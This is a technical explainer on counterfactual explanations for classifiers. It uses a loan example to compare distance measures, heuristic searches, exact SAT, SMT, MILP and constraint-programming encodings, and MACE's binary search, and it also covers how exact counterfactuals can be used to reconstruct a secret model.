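# Counterfactual explanations from SAT solvers and causal models for classifiers with known internals

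## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what does an ordinary search leave unproved?

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision is a statement of what would have had to be different about a case for the decision to come out another way. In the standard example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it had the income been £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) brought the idea into the debate over European data protection law in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They argued that people could use such statements to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without learning how the system works inside. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) stress that counterfactuals are also accurate,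 because each is based on an output that the original system actually gives. Many other methods instead explain a simple model fitted to the original near a given case, and the simple model may be wrong about the original.

The system being explained is usually a classifier, a function that takes a description of a case and returns one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" and "decline". The description consists of features, such as income, debt, age and occupation. Each feature has a domain, the set of values it may take, and a case assigns one value to every feature. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) distinguishes ordered features, such as income, from categorical features, such as occupation, whose values have no order. A counterfactual is an altered version of the case that the classifier puts in a different class.

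Most cases have a great many counterfactuals, nearly all of them useless. An applicant who earned ten times as much would get the loan, and so might an applicant who was somebody else entirely. The definition therefore needs a distance, and the usual problem is to find the altered case x that solves

minimise d(x, x₀) subject to f(x) ≠ f(x₀),

where x₀ is the original case, f is the classifier and d measures how far apart two cases are. With more than two classes, the constraint normally names the class the person wants. A solution is a nearest counterfactual, and there may be several at the same distance. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, give essentially this formulation and describe it as still the one in wide use.

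### A loan decision under three distances

Suppose a lender approves an application if income is above 50 and debt is at most 20, or if income is above 80 whatever the debt (all in thousands). The lender refuses an applicant with income 40 and debt 30. Paying off debt alone won't help, because an income of 40 is too low under either condition. The applicant could get approved by raising income just past 50 and cutting debt to 20, or by raising income just past 80 and leaving the debt alone.

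Which is smaller? Ten thousand of income and ten thousand of debt are not obviously the same amount of change, so the first step is to divide each change by the range of its feature. Let income have a range of 100 and debt a range of 50. The first option costs 10/100 = 0.1 for income and 10/50 = 0.2 for debt, 0.3 in total. The second costs 40/100 = 0.4. The smallest total change alters both features, while the answer with the fewest altered features alters income only. (An income of exactly 50 or 80 fails the rule, so the income changes really cost a hair more than these figures.)

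Three distances are in common use. L0 is the number of features that differ, L1 is the sum of the scaled changes, and L-infinity is the largest scaled change.

| Change | L0 | L1 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income just past 50, debt to 20 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Income just past 80, debt unchanged | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The nearer option under L-infinity is the same as under L1, but L-infinity leaves ties. Once debt has moved by 0.2, income can rise by up to 0.2 without increasing the distance, so incomes of 51 and 60 are equally near. L0 is coarser still, since incomes of 81 and 100 are both one feature away. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, allow weighted sums of the three. Adding L0 and L1 with equal weight gives 2.3 for the first option and 1.4 for the second, so the second becomes the nearer one.

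How the changes are scaled matters as much as how they are summed. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of its values from their median, so a change of a given size counts for less in a feature that varies a lot in the data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, then looked for changes that would bring a student's prediction to the average. With squared Euclidean distance and no scaling, one student's grade-point average went from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4, because grade-point averages span a much narrower range than exam scores. With L1 distance and the median scaling, the grade-point averages did not change. A counterfactual is therefore nearest only under a chosen distance, and a proof that it is nearest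 depends on that choice.

### Constraints on the answer

A counterfactual can satisfy the optimisation problem and still make no sense, such as one with a grade-point average of −1.6. Plausibility constraints restrict counterfactuals to cases that could occur. The weakest constraints require each feature to match its data type and stay within the range found in the training data. Stronger ones also reject unlikely combinations of individually possible values, such as a nineteen-year-old with a doctorate. The benchmark library *CEL* (2026) scores plausibility by the likelihood of the counterfactual under a statistical model of the data. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) uses a neural network trained to reconstruct ordinary cases, and treats a badly reconstructed counterfactual as an outlier.

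Actionability constraints limit a counterfactual to changes that are possible for the person. Some features, such as place of birth, must keep their original values, and others, such as age, can change in only one direction. Karimi and colleagues write these constraints as xⱼ = x̂ⱼ or xⱼ ≥ x̂ⱼ, where x̂ⱼ is the original value of feature j.

Constraints remove candidates, so adding one can increase the distance to the nearest counterfactual but never reduce it. Karimi and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on US census records and found that the L1-nearest counterfactual changed the person's age in about a fifth of cases. Forbidding that change doubled the distance on average. In the loan example, an applicant who cannot reduce debt this year has to take the 0.4 option, and if their income also cannot exceed 75, no counterfactual exists.

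### Three searches

Artelt and colleagues observe that most methods for computing counterfactuals are heuristics, which return a point that meets the constraint but don't guarantee that it is optimal. Three of these methods illustrate how the search works and where it can go wrong.

Wachter and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. For a classifier that outputs a score f(x), they minimise λ(f(x) − y′)² + d(x₀, x), where y′ is the desired score and λ is a weight. When λ is small, the distance term dominates and x stays close to the original. They then raise λ and solve again, repeating until the score is close enough to the target. They use ADAM, a gradient method, so the score has to vary smoothly with the features. The lender's yes-or-no rule has no slope to follow. With a smoothed version of the rule, there would be two local minima, one near income 50 and debt 20 and the other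 near income 80 and debt 30, and the search could end in either. To deal with local minima, Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result, which makes finding the closest counterfactual more likely but doesn't prove that they have found it.

Growing Spheres, presented by Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017) in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, needs only query access, the ability to submit inputs and see outputs. It samples points in a small ball around the case and halves the radius until every sampled point has the original class. Then it samples outward in thin spherical layers until some point falls in the other class. A second stage simplifies that point by resetting its smallest change to the original value, then the next smallest, until a reset undoes the new decision. It returns the last point that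 kept the new decision. The objective it is meant to minimise is Euclidean distance plus a weight times the number of altered features. In the loan example, it misses a better solution. The first stage lands near income 50 and debt 20, about 0.22 from the original case. Income changed least, but resetting it brings back the refusal, so the procedure stops and returns a point that alters both features. With the weight at 1, as in the experiments of Laugel and colleagues, the objective at that point is about 2.22. Raising income alone would give 1.4, but the procedure never tests that change. Laugel and colleagues call the method a heuristic that approximates the solution.

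DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), by Mothilal and colleagues, produces several counterfactuals at once. Its loss combines a term for reaching the desired class, a term for average distance from the original case, and a reward for diversity. The diversity reward is the determinant of a matrix with entries 1/(1 + distance between two of the counterfactuals). The determinant is zero for a pair of identical points and about 0.56 for the two loan options, which lie 0.5 apart in L1. The class term drops to zero once the score is safely past the threshold, so it does not push income to its maximum. Gradient descent runs from random starting points for at most 5,000 steps, and then a greedy pass undoes small changes to numerical features where doing so keeps the desired class. Users can set ranges and name the features that may change. Because the loss is non-convex and can have several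 local minima, Mothilal and colleagues do not guarantee that every returned point is valid. The loss also trades nearness for diversity, so the search does not strictly aim for the nearest counterfactual. The DiCE software now also offers random, genetic and tree-based search for classifiers without gradients, according to InterpretML's *Quick introduction to generating counterfactual explanations using DiCE*.

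### What one run of the classifier can check

Suppose one of these searches returns income 81 and debt 30. Running the lender's rule once confirms the approval, but it doesn't show that this is the nearest approved case. For that, the lender would have to refuse every case less than 0.41 away. That condition fails here, and a sample that happened to land on income 51 and debt 20 would reveal it. But if no nearer sample is approved, a narrow approved region may still lie between the samples. Trying every case works only when there are few of them. If income takes whole values from 0 to 100 and debt from 0 to 50, a user could submit all 5,151 combinations, but twenty features with ten values each give 10²⁰ combinations, which is too many to try.

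Someone who can read the rule can work out, without sampling, how close a counterfactual can be. Every approved case has either income above 50 and debt at most 20, which puts it more than 0.1 + 0.2 from the applicant, or income above 80, which puts it more than 0.4 away. So no approved case lies within 0.3 of the applicant, and a counterfactual just over 0.3 away is as close as any can be.

A search that finds no counterfactual also doesn't prove that the applicant has none, because it may have missed one. Benchmark scores don't provide the missing proof either. *CEL*, for instance, measures proximity as the distance between the original case and the counterfactual the method found, which doesn't show whether a closer one exists.

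### Solvers

An exact method encodes the classifier itself and proves a property of its answer, such as that no nearer counterfactual exists. It uses a general-purpose solver for the proof, such as a SAT solver, which takes a formula in true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. For example, it can satisfy "(p or q) and (p or not q)" by setting p to true. Adding "and not p" makes the formula unsatisfiable. Each bracketed part is a clause, a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true.

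An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver extends this to statements about numbers, so we can enter the lender's rule almost as written. When we add the condition that the total change be at most 0.3, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which automates the short argument above.

MaxSAT has hard clauses, which must hold, and soft clauses, which carry weights. It minimizes the total weight of the violated soft clauses. If approval is a hard clause, and "income stays at 40" and "debt stays at 30" are soft clauses with weight 1 each, the best solution violates only the income clause, which makes it the L0 answer, the one that changes the fewest features.

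Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) minimises a linear cost under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A variable limited to 0 or 1 can select which of the lender's two routes applies. Constraint programming (CP) searches over finite domains and removes values that the constraints rule out. For example, with debt fixed at 30 and approval required, it removes every income up to 80.

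Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, points out that SAT, SMT and MILP solvers are exact if they get enough time, though they can run out of it. Marques-Silva also holds that explanation methods that ignore a model's internals offer no guarantee of rigour. This is too harsh on counterfactual search in one respect, since anyone can check that a returned point changes the decision. But the criticism holds for minimality, because the search doesn't prove that no smaller change would also work.

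Exact methods and heuristic searches can both explain a classifier that wasn't built for the purpose. Karimi and colleagues, for example, trained decision trees, random forests, logistic regressions and small neural networks with an ordinary software library, mostly at default settings, and translated them into formulas only afterward. Unlike heuristic searches, exact methods also provide a proof with the answer.

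### Structural causal models

So far the applicant's income and debt have moved independently, as if a rise in one had no effect on the other. A structural causal model drops that assumption. It is a set of equations, one per variable, stating how each variable is determined by its causes and by background factors that nobody observes. Suppose income depends only on background factors, and

debt = 45 − 0.5 × income + u,

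where u stands for everything else that affects this person's debt. With income 40 and debt 30, u must be 5. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside and replaces its equation, leaving the other equations and the background factors alone. Setting income to 60 gives a debt of 45 − 30 + 5 = 20, and the lender approves. Setting debt to 20 leaves income at 40, because debt does not appear in the equation for income, and the refusal stands.

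Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models. One use they had in mind was checking a file for mistakes, where a wrongly recorded income does not alter the recorded debt. They also thought accurate causal models were too difficult to build and to explain to a lay audience. Artelt and colleagues still describe the equations in these models as often unknown in practice, so someone has to estimate them from data or get them from experts.

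## What must be known about a classifier to write it as a formula, and how is it written?

To reason about a classifier, a solver needs a formula that represents it. Karimi and colleagues call this the characteristic formula, φ(x, y), which is true exactly when the classifier gives output y for input x. Suppose an applicant gets output 0, a refusal. Setting y = 1 in φ leaves a condition on x alone, and the inputs that satisfy it are exactly the applicant's counterfactuals. Their method, MACE (Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations), adds a limit on the distance from the applicant's original input and passes both constraints to an SMT solver.

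The form of φ depends on the type of classifier, and so does the list of internals that someone must know to write it.

### Decision trees

The lender's rule is equivalent to a small decision tree. The first node compares income with 80 and leads to approval if income is higher. Otherwise a second node compares income with 50 and leads to refusal if income is no higher. For incomes in between, a third node compares debt with 20. The tree has four leaves, with one path from the root to each. Writing y = 1 for approval, φ is the disjunction (the "or") of the four paths:

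(income > 80 and y = 1)  
or (income ≤ 50 and y = 0)  
or (50 < income ≤ 80 and debt ≤ 20 and y = 1)  
or (50 < income ≤ 80 and debt > 20 and y = 0).

For the refused applicant with income 40 and debt 30, setting y = 1 removes the second and fourth lines and leaves "income > 80, or 50 < income ≤ 80 and debt ≤ 20", which is the lender's rule again.

Karimi and colleagues join the paths with "and" in their main text. This must be a slip, because no income is both above 80 and at most 50, so the formula would be false for everyone. Their appendix uses "or". Joining the paths with "and" does work if each path is written as an implication, such as "if income > 80, then y = 1".

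To write the formula, we need to know the feature and threshold at each node, which branch a value equal to the threshold takes, and the class at each leaf. We don't need to know how the lender built the tree or from what data.

### From programs to formulas

MACE derives such formulas from code. Karimi and colleagues require the classifier as a program of assignments, conditionals, loops with a fixed bound and return statements. They unroll the loops and rename variables so that no variable receives a value twice in one run. Then they build one path formula for each possible run. An assignment z := e adds the equation z = e. A conditional adds its test to the formulas for runs that take one branch and the negated test to the formulas for runs that take the other. For two commands in sequence, they combine each path through the first with each path through the second. The characteristic formula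 is the disjunction of all the path formulas.

A program that evaluates 100 trees with 32 leaves each has up to 32¹⁰⁰ of these combinations, far too many to write down. It is better to keep auxiliary variables for the intermediate results, write one small formula per tree or per instruction, and join the formulas with "and". Karimi and colleagues do this in their neural-network example. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, requires that for every assignment to the feature variables, some assignment to the auxiliary variables satisfies the joined formula with the classifier's actual class, and none satisfies it with a different class.

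### Logistic regression and neural networks

A logistic regression computes a weighted sum s of the features, turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and approves if the probability reaches a cut-off. The sigmoid would be awkward for a solver, but it always increases with s. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, point out that we can therefore apply its inverse to the cut-off and keep only a linear inequality. For example, let

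s = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 2.

With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender approves the applicant when s ≥ 0, or income − 2 × debt ≥ 20. With a cut-off of 0.8, the condition becomes s ≥ ln 4, or income − 2 × debt ≥ 33.9. Writing the formula requires knowing the weights, the constant, the cut-off, and any rescaling the lender's software applies to the features beforehand.

Most of the neural networks that exact methods handle consist of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs z̃ = max(0, z). Karimi and colleagues write it as two cases:

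(z̃ = z and z ≥ 0) or (z̃ = 0 and z < 0).

The final unit gets a similar pair, (y = 1 and z ≥ 0) or (y = 0 and z < 0), and the characteristic formula joins all the units with "and". Every statement in it is linear, though a sigmoid inside a hidden layer would have no exact linear form. Writing the formula requires every weight and constant and the layout of the connections. Karimi and colleagues' experiments used networks with two hidden layers of ten units each, which gives 20 two-way choices and up to about a million combinations of cases.

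MILP has no "or", so a 0-or-1 variable δ selects the case:

z̃ ≥ z, z̃ ≥ 0, z̃ ≤ z + M(1 − δ), z̃ ≤ Mδ.

The inequalities force z̃ = z when δ = 1 and z̃ = 0 when δ = 0. M is a constant at least as large as the largest possible value of |z|. Choosing M requires knowing the range of each feature, and the network doesn't contain these ranges.

### Forests and boosted trees

The trees in a random forest learn separately, whereas each new tree in a boosted ensemble corrects the errors of the earlier ones. In both, a case reaches one leaf of every tree, and the scores at those leaves add up. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, write the score of class y as

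s_y(x) = b_y + Σₜ wₜ sₜ,ᵧ(x),

where sₜ,ᵧ is the score that tree t gives to class y, wₜ is the weight of the tree and b_y is a constant. The class with the highest score is the output. Someone who wants to encode the ensemble needs all of these numbers as well as the structure of every tree.

CPCF, their encoding for constraint programming, starts by simplifying the numerical features. For each feature, it collects the thresholds from all the trees, sorts them and cuts the feature's range at each one. The solver then chooses an interval instead of an exact value. In the loan tree, income has two thresholds and debt has one, which leaves six combinations:

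| | Debt ≤ 20 | Debt > 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Income ≤ 50 | refuse | refuse |
| 50 < income ≤ 80 | approve | refuse |
| Income > 80 | approve | approve |

Replacing a numerical value with its interval loses nothing about the classifier. A tree uses a numerical feature only by comparing it with thresholds, so two values with no threshold between them take the same branch at every node, reach the same leaves and get the same scores. The encoding also keeps the distances, because the shortest move into an interval ends at its nearer edge, and CPCF stores the length of that move for each interval. In scikit-learn, a common machine-learning library, a value equal to a threshold goes with the smaller values. In XGBoost, a library for boosted trees, it goes with the larger ones, so CPCF includes the lower edge of each interval instead of the upper one. Intervals would not work for logistic regression,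 where the decision can change at any income, depending on the debt.

Next, CPCF adds a 0-or-1 variable for each leaf, which is 1 if the counterfactual reaches that leaf. An implication links each variable to the conditions on the path to its leaf. For the third path of the loan tree, "leaf variable = 1" implies that income is in the middle interval and debt in the lower one. The implications alone would allow a solution that reaches no leaf, so CPCF also requires exactly one leaf per tree. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) presents OCEAN, an older MILP encoding that uses linear constraints on continuous and 0-or-1 variables for the same purpose.

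A SAT or MaxSAT solver has no interval variables, so an encoding by Raevskaya and Lehtonen, which Khouna and colleagues extend, uses one true-or-false variable per threshold. Let a stand for "income ≤ 50", b for "income ≤ 80" and c for "debt ≤ 20". The clause (not a or b) excludes an income that is at most 50 yet above 80. If z is the variable for the leaf on the third path, that leaf's implication becomes the three clauses (not z or not a), (not z or b) and (not z or c).

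### Hard and soft voting

The last part of the encoding combines the trees. In hard voting, each tree contributes one vote to one class. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ stand for approval by three trees, a majority is

(y₁ or y₂) and (y₁ or y₃) and (y₂ or y₃),

which involves no arithmetic. For larger forests, there are compact ways to express "at least k of these variables are true" in clauses. Hard voting therefore suits SAT solvers. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, gave random forests a purely propositional encoding, one with true-or-false variables only. They contrast it with earlier work on boosted trees and neural networks, which needed SMT or MILP.

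In soft voting, each leaf contributes a numerical score to every class. Suppose three equally weighted trees give approval scores of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1, and refusal scores of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.9. Hard voting would approve the applicant by two votes to one, but soft voting would refuse them because the average approval score is only 0.4. The formula therefore has to include the scores, as a weighted sum of the leaf variables that must exceed zero by a small margin. A MILP solver accepts such a sum directly. CPCF's solver does too, but only with whole numbers, so Khouna and colleagues multiply the scores by 10⁹ and round. For the MaxSAT version, they also have to encode the addition as clauses, which makes the formula much larger.

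The encoding has to match the voting rule the software uses. Khouna and colleagues obtained hard-voting forests by training forests with scikit-learn and then replacing the scores at each leaf with a single vote. A majority-vote encoding of an unmodified scikit-learn forest therefore describes a different classifier.

### Compiling a classifier into a decision diagram

Some classifiers, such as naive Bayes, have no paths to read off. A naive Bayes classifier multiplies the probabilities of the feature values in each class, as if the features were independent. In *A Symbolic Approach for Counterfactual Explanations*, Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues (2022) first compile such a classifier into an ordered binary decision diagram. The diagram resembles a tree of yes-or-no tests, but the tests come in the same order on every path, and paths can merge where the remaining tests are the same.

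For the loan rule, let the tests be q ("income above 80"), p ("income above 50") and r ("debt at most 20"), in that order. Two paths end in refusal. On one, q and p are false. On the other, q is false, p is true and r is false. A case gets approval exactly when it follows neither path, so we can negate each path and join the results:

(q or p) and (q or not p or r).

These two clauses are equivalent to the classifier. The applicant's values add three more clauses, "not q", "not p" and "not r". Together, the five clauses are unsatisfiable, because the classifier refuses this applicant. To explain an approval, Boumazouza and colleagues apply the same steps to the negated classifier.

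They tried this on synthetic naive Bayes classifiers of increasing size. With 5 features, the average diagram had 9 nodes and produced 3 clauses. With 20 features, it had 1,020 nodes and produced about 27,000 clauses, which took four minutes to write. With 25 features, it had 8,626 nodes and produced about 685,000 clauses, which took 91 hours. They only have to do this once per classifier, but the growth is steep, partly because they chose to add no auxiliary variables so that explanations would mention only the original features. Without such variables, they have to list every path to refusal, and a diagram with many merging paths has far more paths than nodes. Marques-Silva also regards compilation as hard to scale to complex models.

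### Levels of access

All of these encodings require full model access. Other kinds of access support other methods:

| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Queries | Submitting cases and seeing the class, sometimes with probabilities; search by sampling |
| Gradients | Seeing how the score responds to each feature; search by gradient descent |
| Training data | Looking up recorded cases and the range of each feature |
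| Full parameters | Running the classifier, computing any gradients it has and writing its characteristic formula |

Full parameters include the first two levels but not the training data, and training data alone don't determine the parameters. How much a gradient reveals depends on the classifier. For a linear score, the gradient is the list of weights. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits earlier work by Milli and colleagues with showing that gradient explanations are enough to reconstruct linear models exactly. For a decision tree, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it reveals almost nothing.

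MACE needs the classifier's full program, including all its parameters. Karimi and colleagues call it "model-agnostic" because it accepts any classifier that can be written as a program. Marques-Silva reserves that term for methods that need no knowledge of the model, and calls methods that encode the model "model-aware". By that definition MACE is model-aware. The lender could therefore run it, but an applicant who sees only the lender's website could not.

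### Surrogates

Someone who can only query a classifier can encode a substitute for it, called a surrogate. *ASTERYX* (Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues, 2021) does this for classifiers with yes-or-no features. It samples cases that differ from the original in at most a set number of features, queries the classifier for the class of each, and trains a random forest on the results as the surrogate. It then turns each tree into clauses by negating its paths to refusal, adds a majority vote, and uses a SAT-based tool to list the minimal sets of features whose reversal changes the output. ASTERYX uses a surrogate when the classifier has no direct encoding or one that is too large.

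In one example, a neural network predicts the party of a member of Congress from 16 yes-or-no votes. Boumazouza and colleagues fitted a forest of three trees to imitate the network on cases near a member it classifies as a Democrat. The forest yielded four counterfactuals, each reversing two votes, such as those on freezing physicians' fees and on education spending. The solver proved that reversing both votes changes the forest's output and that reversing only one does not. These proofs do not apply to the network, which the forest matched on about 92% of the neighbouring cases.

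A single query would show whether the network also changes its output, but not whether the change to the input is minimal. A user could test all 16 single reversals here, but the same paper also explains classifiers of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. A counterfactual that reverses many of those pixels has too many smaller alternatives to test.

Across the digit classifiers and three other datasets, the surrogates' average accuracy ranged from 82% to 99%. These averages are over sampled cases, so even 99% does not guarantee accuracy near the decision boundary, where counterfactuals lie. A slight error in the surrogate's boundary is enough to make a counterfactual wrong. In a companion paper, *A Model-Agnostic SAT-based approach for Symbolic Explanation Enumeration*, Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues (2022) describe the logical representation as "almost equivalent" to the classifier.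 The formula is exactly equivalent to the surrogate forest, so any mismatch comes from replacing the classifier with the forest.

### Samples

Marques-Silva also mentions that people without the parameters can apply the formal definitions to a sample of the classifier's behaviour, such as its training data. Someone with the lender's records could prove that every recorded applicant with an income below 50 was refused, but the proof wouldn't cover applicants outside those records.

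The simplest method of this kind for counterfactuals is Minimum Observable, which Karimi and colleagues use as a baseline. It returns the closest recorded case in the other class. Suppose only two approved applicants are on record, one with income 60 and debt 18 and the other with income 90 and debt 30. The method returns the first, at a distance of 0.2 + 0.24 = 0.44, although a change of just over 0.3 would have been enough for approval. The returned case has the advantage of having actually occurred, but it belongs to a real person, and Otto and colleagues cite two studies of the resulting privacy problems.

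### What no classifier contains

Knowing all of a classifier's parameters is not enough to ensure a useful counterfactual, because the parameters don't exclude implausible inputs. The loan tree approves an applicant with an income of 51 and a debt of −5. A logistic regression that represents marital status as a group of 0-or-1 inputs computes a score even for someone who is both married and single. Karimi and colleagues therefore add their plausibility constraints as separate formulas.

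CPCF also takes its plausibility test from outside the classifier, in the form of an isolation forest supplied by the user. An isolation forest is a set of trees that separate cases by random splits, so unusual cases end up alone after only a few splits. Khouna and colleagues train it on examples of the desired class, encode it with the same kind of leaf variables and path implications as the classifier, and require the counterfactual's average path to have a minimum length.

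The same applies to feasible actions, since two people with identical inputs may have different options. Causal equations are missing too, because the loan tree would be the same whether or not a higher income reduced debt. Khouna and colleagues leave adding them to the formula to future work.

### Reconstructing a classifier from its counterfactuals

If a company keeps its classifier's parameters secret but offers exact counterfactual explanations, those explanations can reveal much of the secret information.

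Under unscaled Euclidean distance, one counterfactual is enough to recover the whole decision rule of the logistic regression above, which approves when income − 2 × debt ≥ 20. For the applicant with income 40 and debt 30, the nearest counterfactual has income 48 and debt 14. The shortest line to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the changes of +8 in income and −16 in debt give the ratio of the weights, 1 to −2. Applying those weights to the counterfactual gives the constant, 48 − 28 = 20.

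Otto and colleagues prove that one exact counterfactual is enough under any norm that is differentiable away from zero, provided the features can take any real value. For L1 and L-infinity, which have corners, they give an upper bound of p + 1 counterfactuals for p features. In the example, the nearest counterfactual under unscaled L1 leaves income unchanged and cuts debt to 10, which gives a point on the boundary but not the boundary's slope.

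Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, reconstruct decision trees and forests. They assume a service that accepts a case and a box of allowed values, and returns the nearest counterfactual inside the box or reports that there is none. The attacker starts with a box that contains every possible case and submits its centre. For the loan tree, with income up to 100 and debt up to 50, the centre has income 50 and debt 25, and the lender refuses it. With the scaled L1 distance, the nearest counterfactual has income just past 50 and debt 20. The attacker cuts the box at both values and submits the centres of the four smaller boxes. Three of these boxes contain no counterfactual, so every case in each has the same class as its centre. In the fourth, with income above 50 and debt above 20, the nearest counterfactual has income just past 80. The attacker cuts this box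 at income 80 and submits the centres of the two parts, neither of which contains a counterfactual. After these seven requests, the attacker has a copy that agrees with the lender's tree on every possible case.

The attack depends on the reports that a box contains no counterfactual, and a heuristic search can't supply those reliably.

In the worst case, the attack needs 2n − 1 requests, where n is the number of cells in the grid of thresholds. The loan tree has six cells, so the bound is 11. Ten features with one threshold each give 1,024 cells. Khouna and colleagues compare the number of requests an attack makes with the number that an attacker with full prior knowledge would need. They prove that no other attack that repeatedly divides the space can guarantee a lower ratio between the two.

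They tested the attack with OCEAN as the source of exact counterfactuals. The attack reached perfect agreement with orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an older exact attack that requires the service to identify the leaf each case reaches. For random forests trained on records of criminal defendants, the number of queries grew more slowly than the number of nodes, since large forests contain a lot of redundancy. However, two attacks that train a new model on the returned counterfactuals did better with heuristic answers from DiCE than with exact ones. Khouna and colleagues think this is because the heuristic answers are more varied and don't all lie next to the boundary.

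Magara and colleagues object that deployed services rarely offer counterfactuals restricted to a box, meaning a permitted range for each feature. DiCE does let applicants set these ranges, and a tool that did so and also gave exact answers would meet the attack's assumptions.

Ordinary predictions can reveal a classifier too. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes earlier work by Tramèr and colleagues, who extracted linear models and decision trees from services that returned confidence values. For a logistic regression on p features, each returned probability gives one linear equation, so p + 1 well-chosen queries determine the weights and the constant. An outsider who has reconstructed a classifier exactly can write its characteristic formula, and whatever a solver proves about the copy also holds for the original. What a solver proves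 about an approximate copy need not hold for the original. Magara and colleagues, for example, train copies on the answers to prediction queries and score them by how often they agree with the original on test cases.

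## How does a solver find the nearest counterfactual and prove that none is nearer?

A single decision tree doesn't require a solver. Each leaf covers a box-shaped region of cases, so it's enough to measure the distance from the applicant to every box of the desired class and take the shortest. The loan tree has two approving leaves, which require total scaled changes of just over 0.3 and just over 0.4, so the nearest counterfactual is in the first.

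In a forest, the regions are overlaps between leaves of different trees, and there can be a vast number of them. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, in *Very Fast, Approximate Counterfactual Explanations for Decision Forests*, say that the computation needed for an exact solution is exponential in the number of leaves. They search only the regions that contain recorded cases, which is fast but can miss the nearest counterfactual. Exact methods consider every region, using a solver to rule out many at a time.

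### Binary search on the distance

MACE, the method of Karimi and colleagues, combines in one formula the condition for the desired output, a limit δ on the distance, and any plausibility and actionability constraints. An SMT solver then returns either a case that satisfies the formula or "unsatisfiable".

Each solver call tests only one value of δ, so MACE runs a binary search. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and tests the midpoint. If the solver returns a case, the upper end moves down to the midpoint, and if it returns "unsatisfiable", the lower end moves up to it. The search stops when the interval is no wider than a chosen tolerance ε, and returns the last case it found and both ends of the interval.

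For the loan applicant with income 40 and debt 30, let the distance be the average of the two scaled changes:

d = ½ × (|income − 40|/100 + |debt − 30|/50).

This halves the earlier totals, so the best possible distance is 0.15. With ε = 0.01, the search takes seven calls:

| δ tested | Answer | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | satisfiable | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | satisfiable | 0 to 0.25 |
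| 0.125 | unsatisfiable | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 0.1875 | satisfiable | 0.125 to 0.1875 |
| 0.1563 | satisfiable | 0.125 to 0.1563 |
| 0.1406 | unsatisfiable | 0.1406 to 0.1563 |
| 0.1484 | unsatisfiable | 0.1484 to 0.1563 |

At δ = 0.1563, the solver might return income 51 and debt 20, at a distance of 0.155. It might instead return income 50.5 and debt 19.8, because it can return any case that satisfies the formula.

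The search assumes that distances stay between 0 and 1. Karimi and colleagues use a weighted sum of L0, L1 and L-infinity, and try to keep it in this range by requiring (α + β)/J + γ = 1, where α, β and γ are the three weights and J is the number of features. With two features and L1 alone, this constraint gives β = 2 and distances of up to 4. They should have multiplied by J instead of dividing, which gives β = ½ and makes the distance the average used here.

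### Why "unsatisfiable" is a proof

If the formula for some δ is unsatisfiable, no allowed case within δ of the applicant is approved, so the lower end of the interval is always a proved lower bound on the distance to the nearest counterfactual. Once the solver has returned a case, the upper end is a distance within which a counterfactual exists. The distance to the nearest counterfactual therefore lies between the two ends, and the returned case is at most ε farther from the applicant than the nearest one.

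In the last call in the table, a δ of 0.1484 limits the total scaled change to about 0.297. That rules out qualifying through income alone, which requires a change of more than 0.4. Qualifying through lower debt requires an income change above 0.1, which leaves less than 0.197 for debt, but debt has to change by at least 0.2. Combining bounds this way to eliminate one variable at a time is called Fourier–Motzkin elimination, and Karimi and colleagues mention it as a way to decide linear formulas like these. Modern solvers also record which conditions led to a contradiction and skip every later case that contains them, so they don't have to visit each region of a forest separately.

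Each call halves the interval, so reaching a tolerance of ε takes log₂(1/ε) calls, rounded up. A tolerance of 0.01 takes 7 calls, 0.001 takes 10 and 0.00001 takes 17.

The search can't show that no counterfactual exists, as happens when the applicant can't reduce debt and can't earn more than 75. Every call then returns "unsatisfiable" and the lower end moves towards 1, but the algorithm never tests δ = 1 itself. One extra call without the distance limit would determine whether a counterfactual exists, since "unsatisfiable" would then mean that the applicant has none at any distance.

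### Choosing the tolerance

For L0, any tolerance ε below 1/J gives the exact optimum, because the share of features that change moves in steps of 1/J. For L1, the solver's answer can still be farther away than the nearest counterfactual by up to ε. In the loan example, an ε of 0.01 in the average distance is 0.02 in the total, which is as much as two thousand of income.

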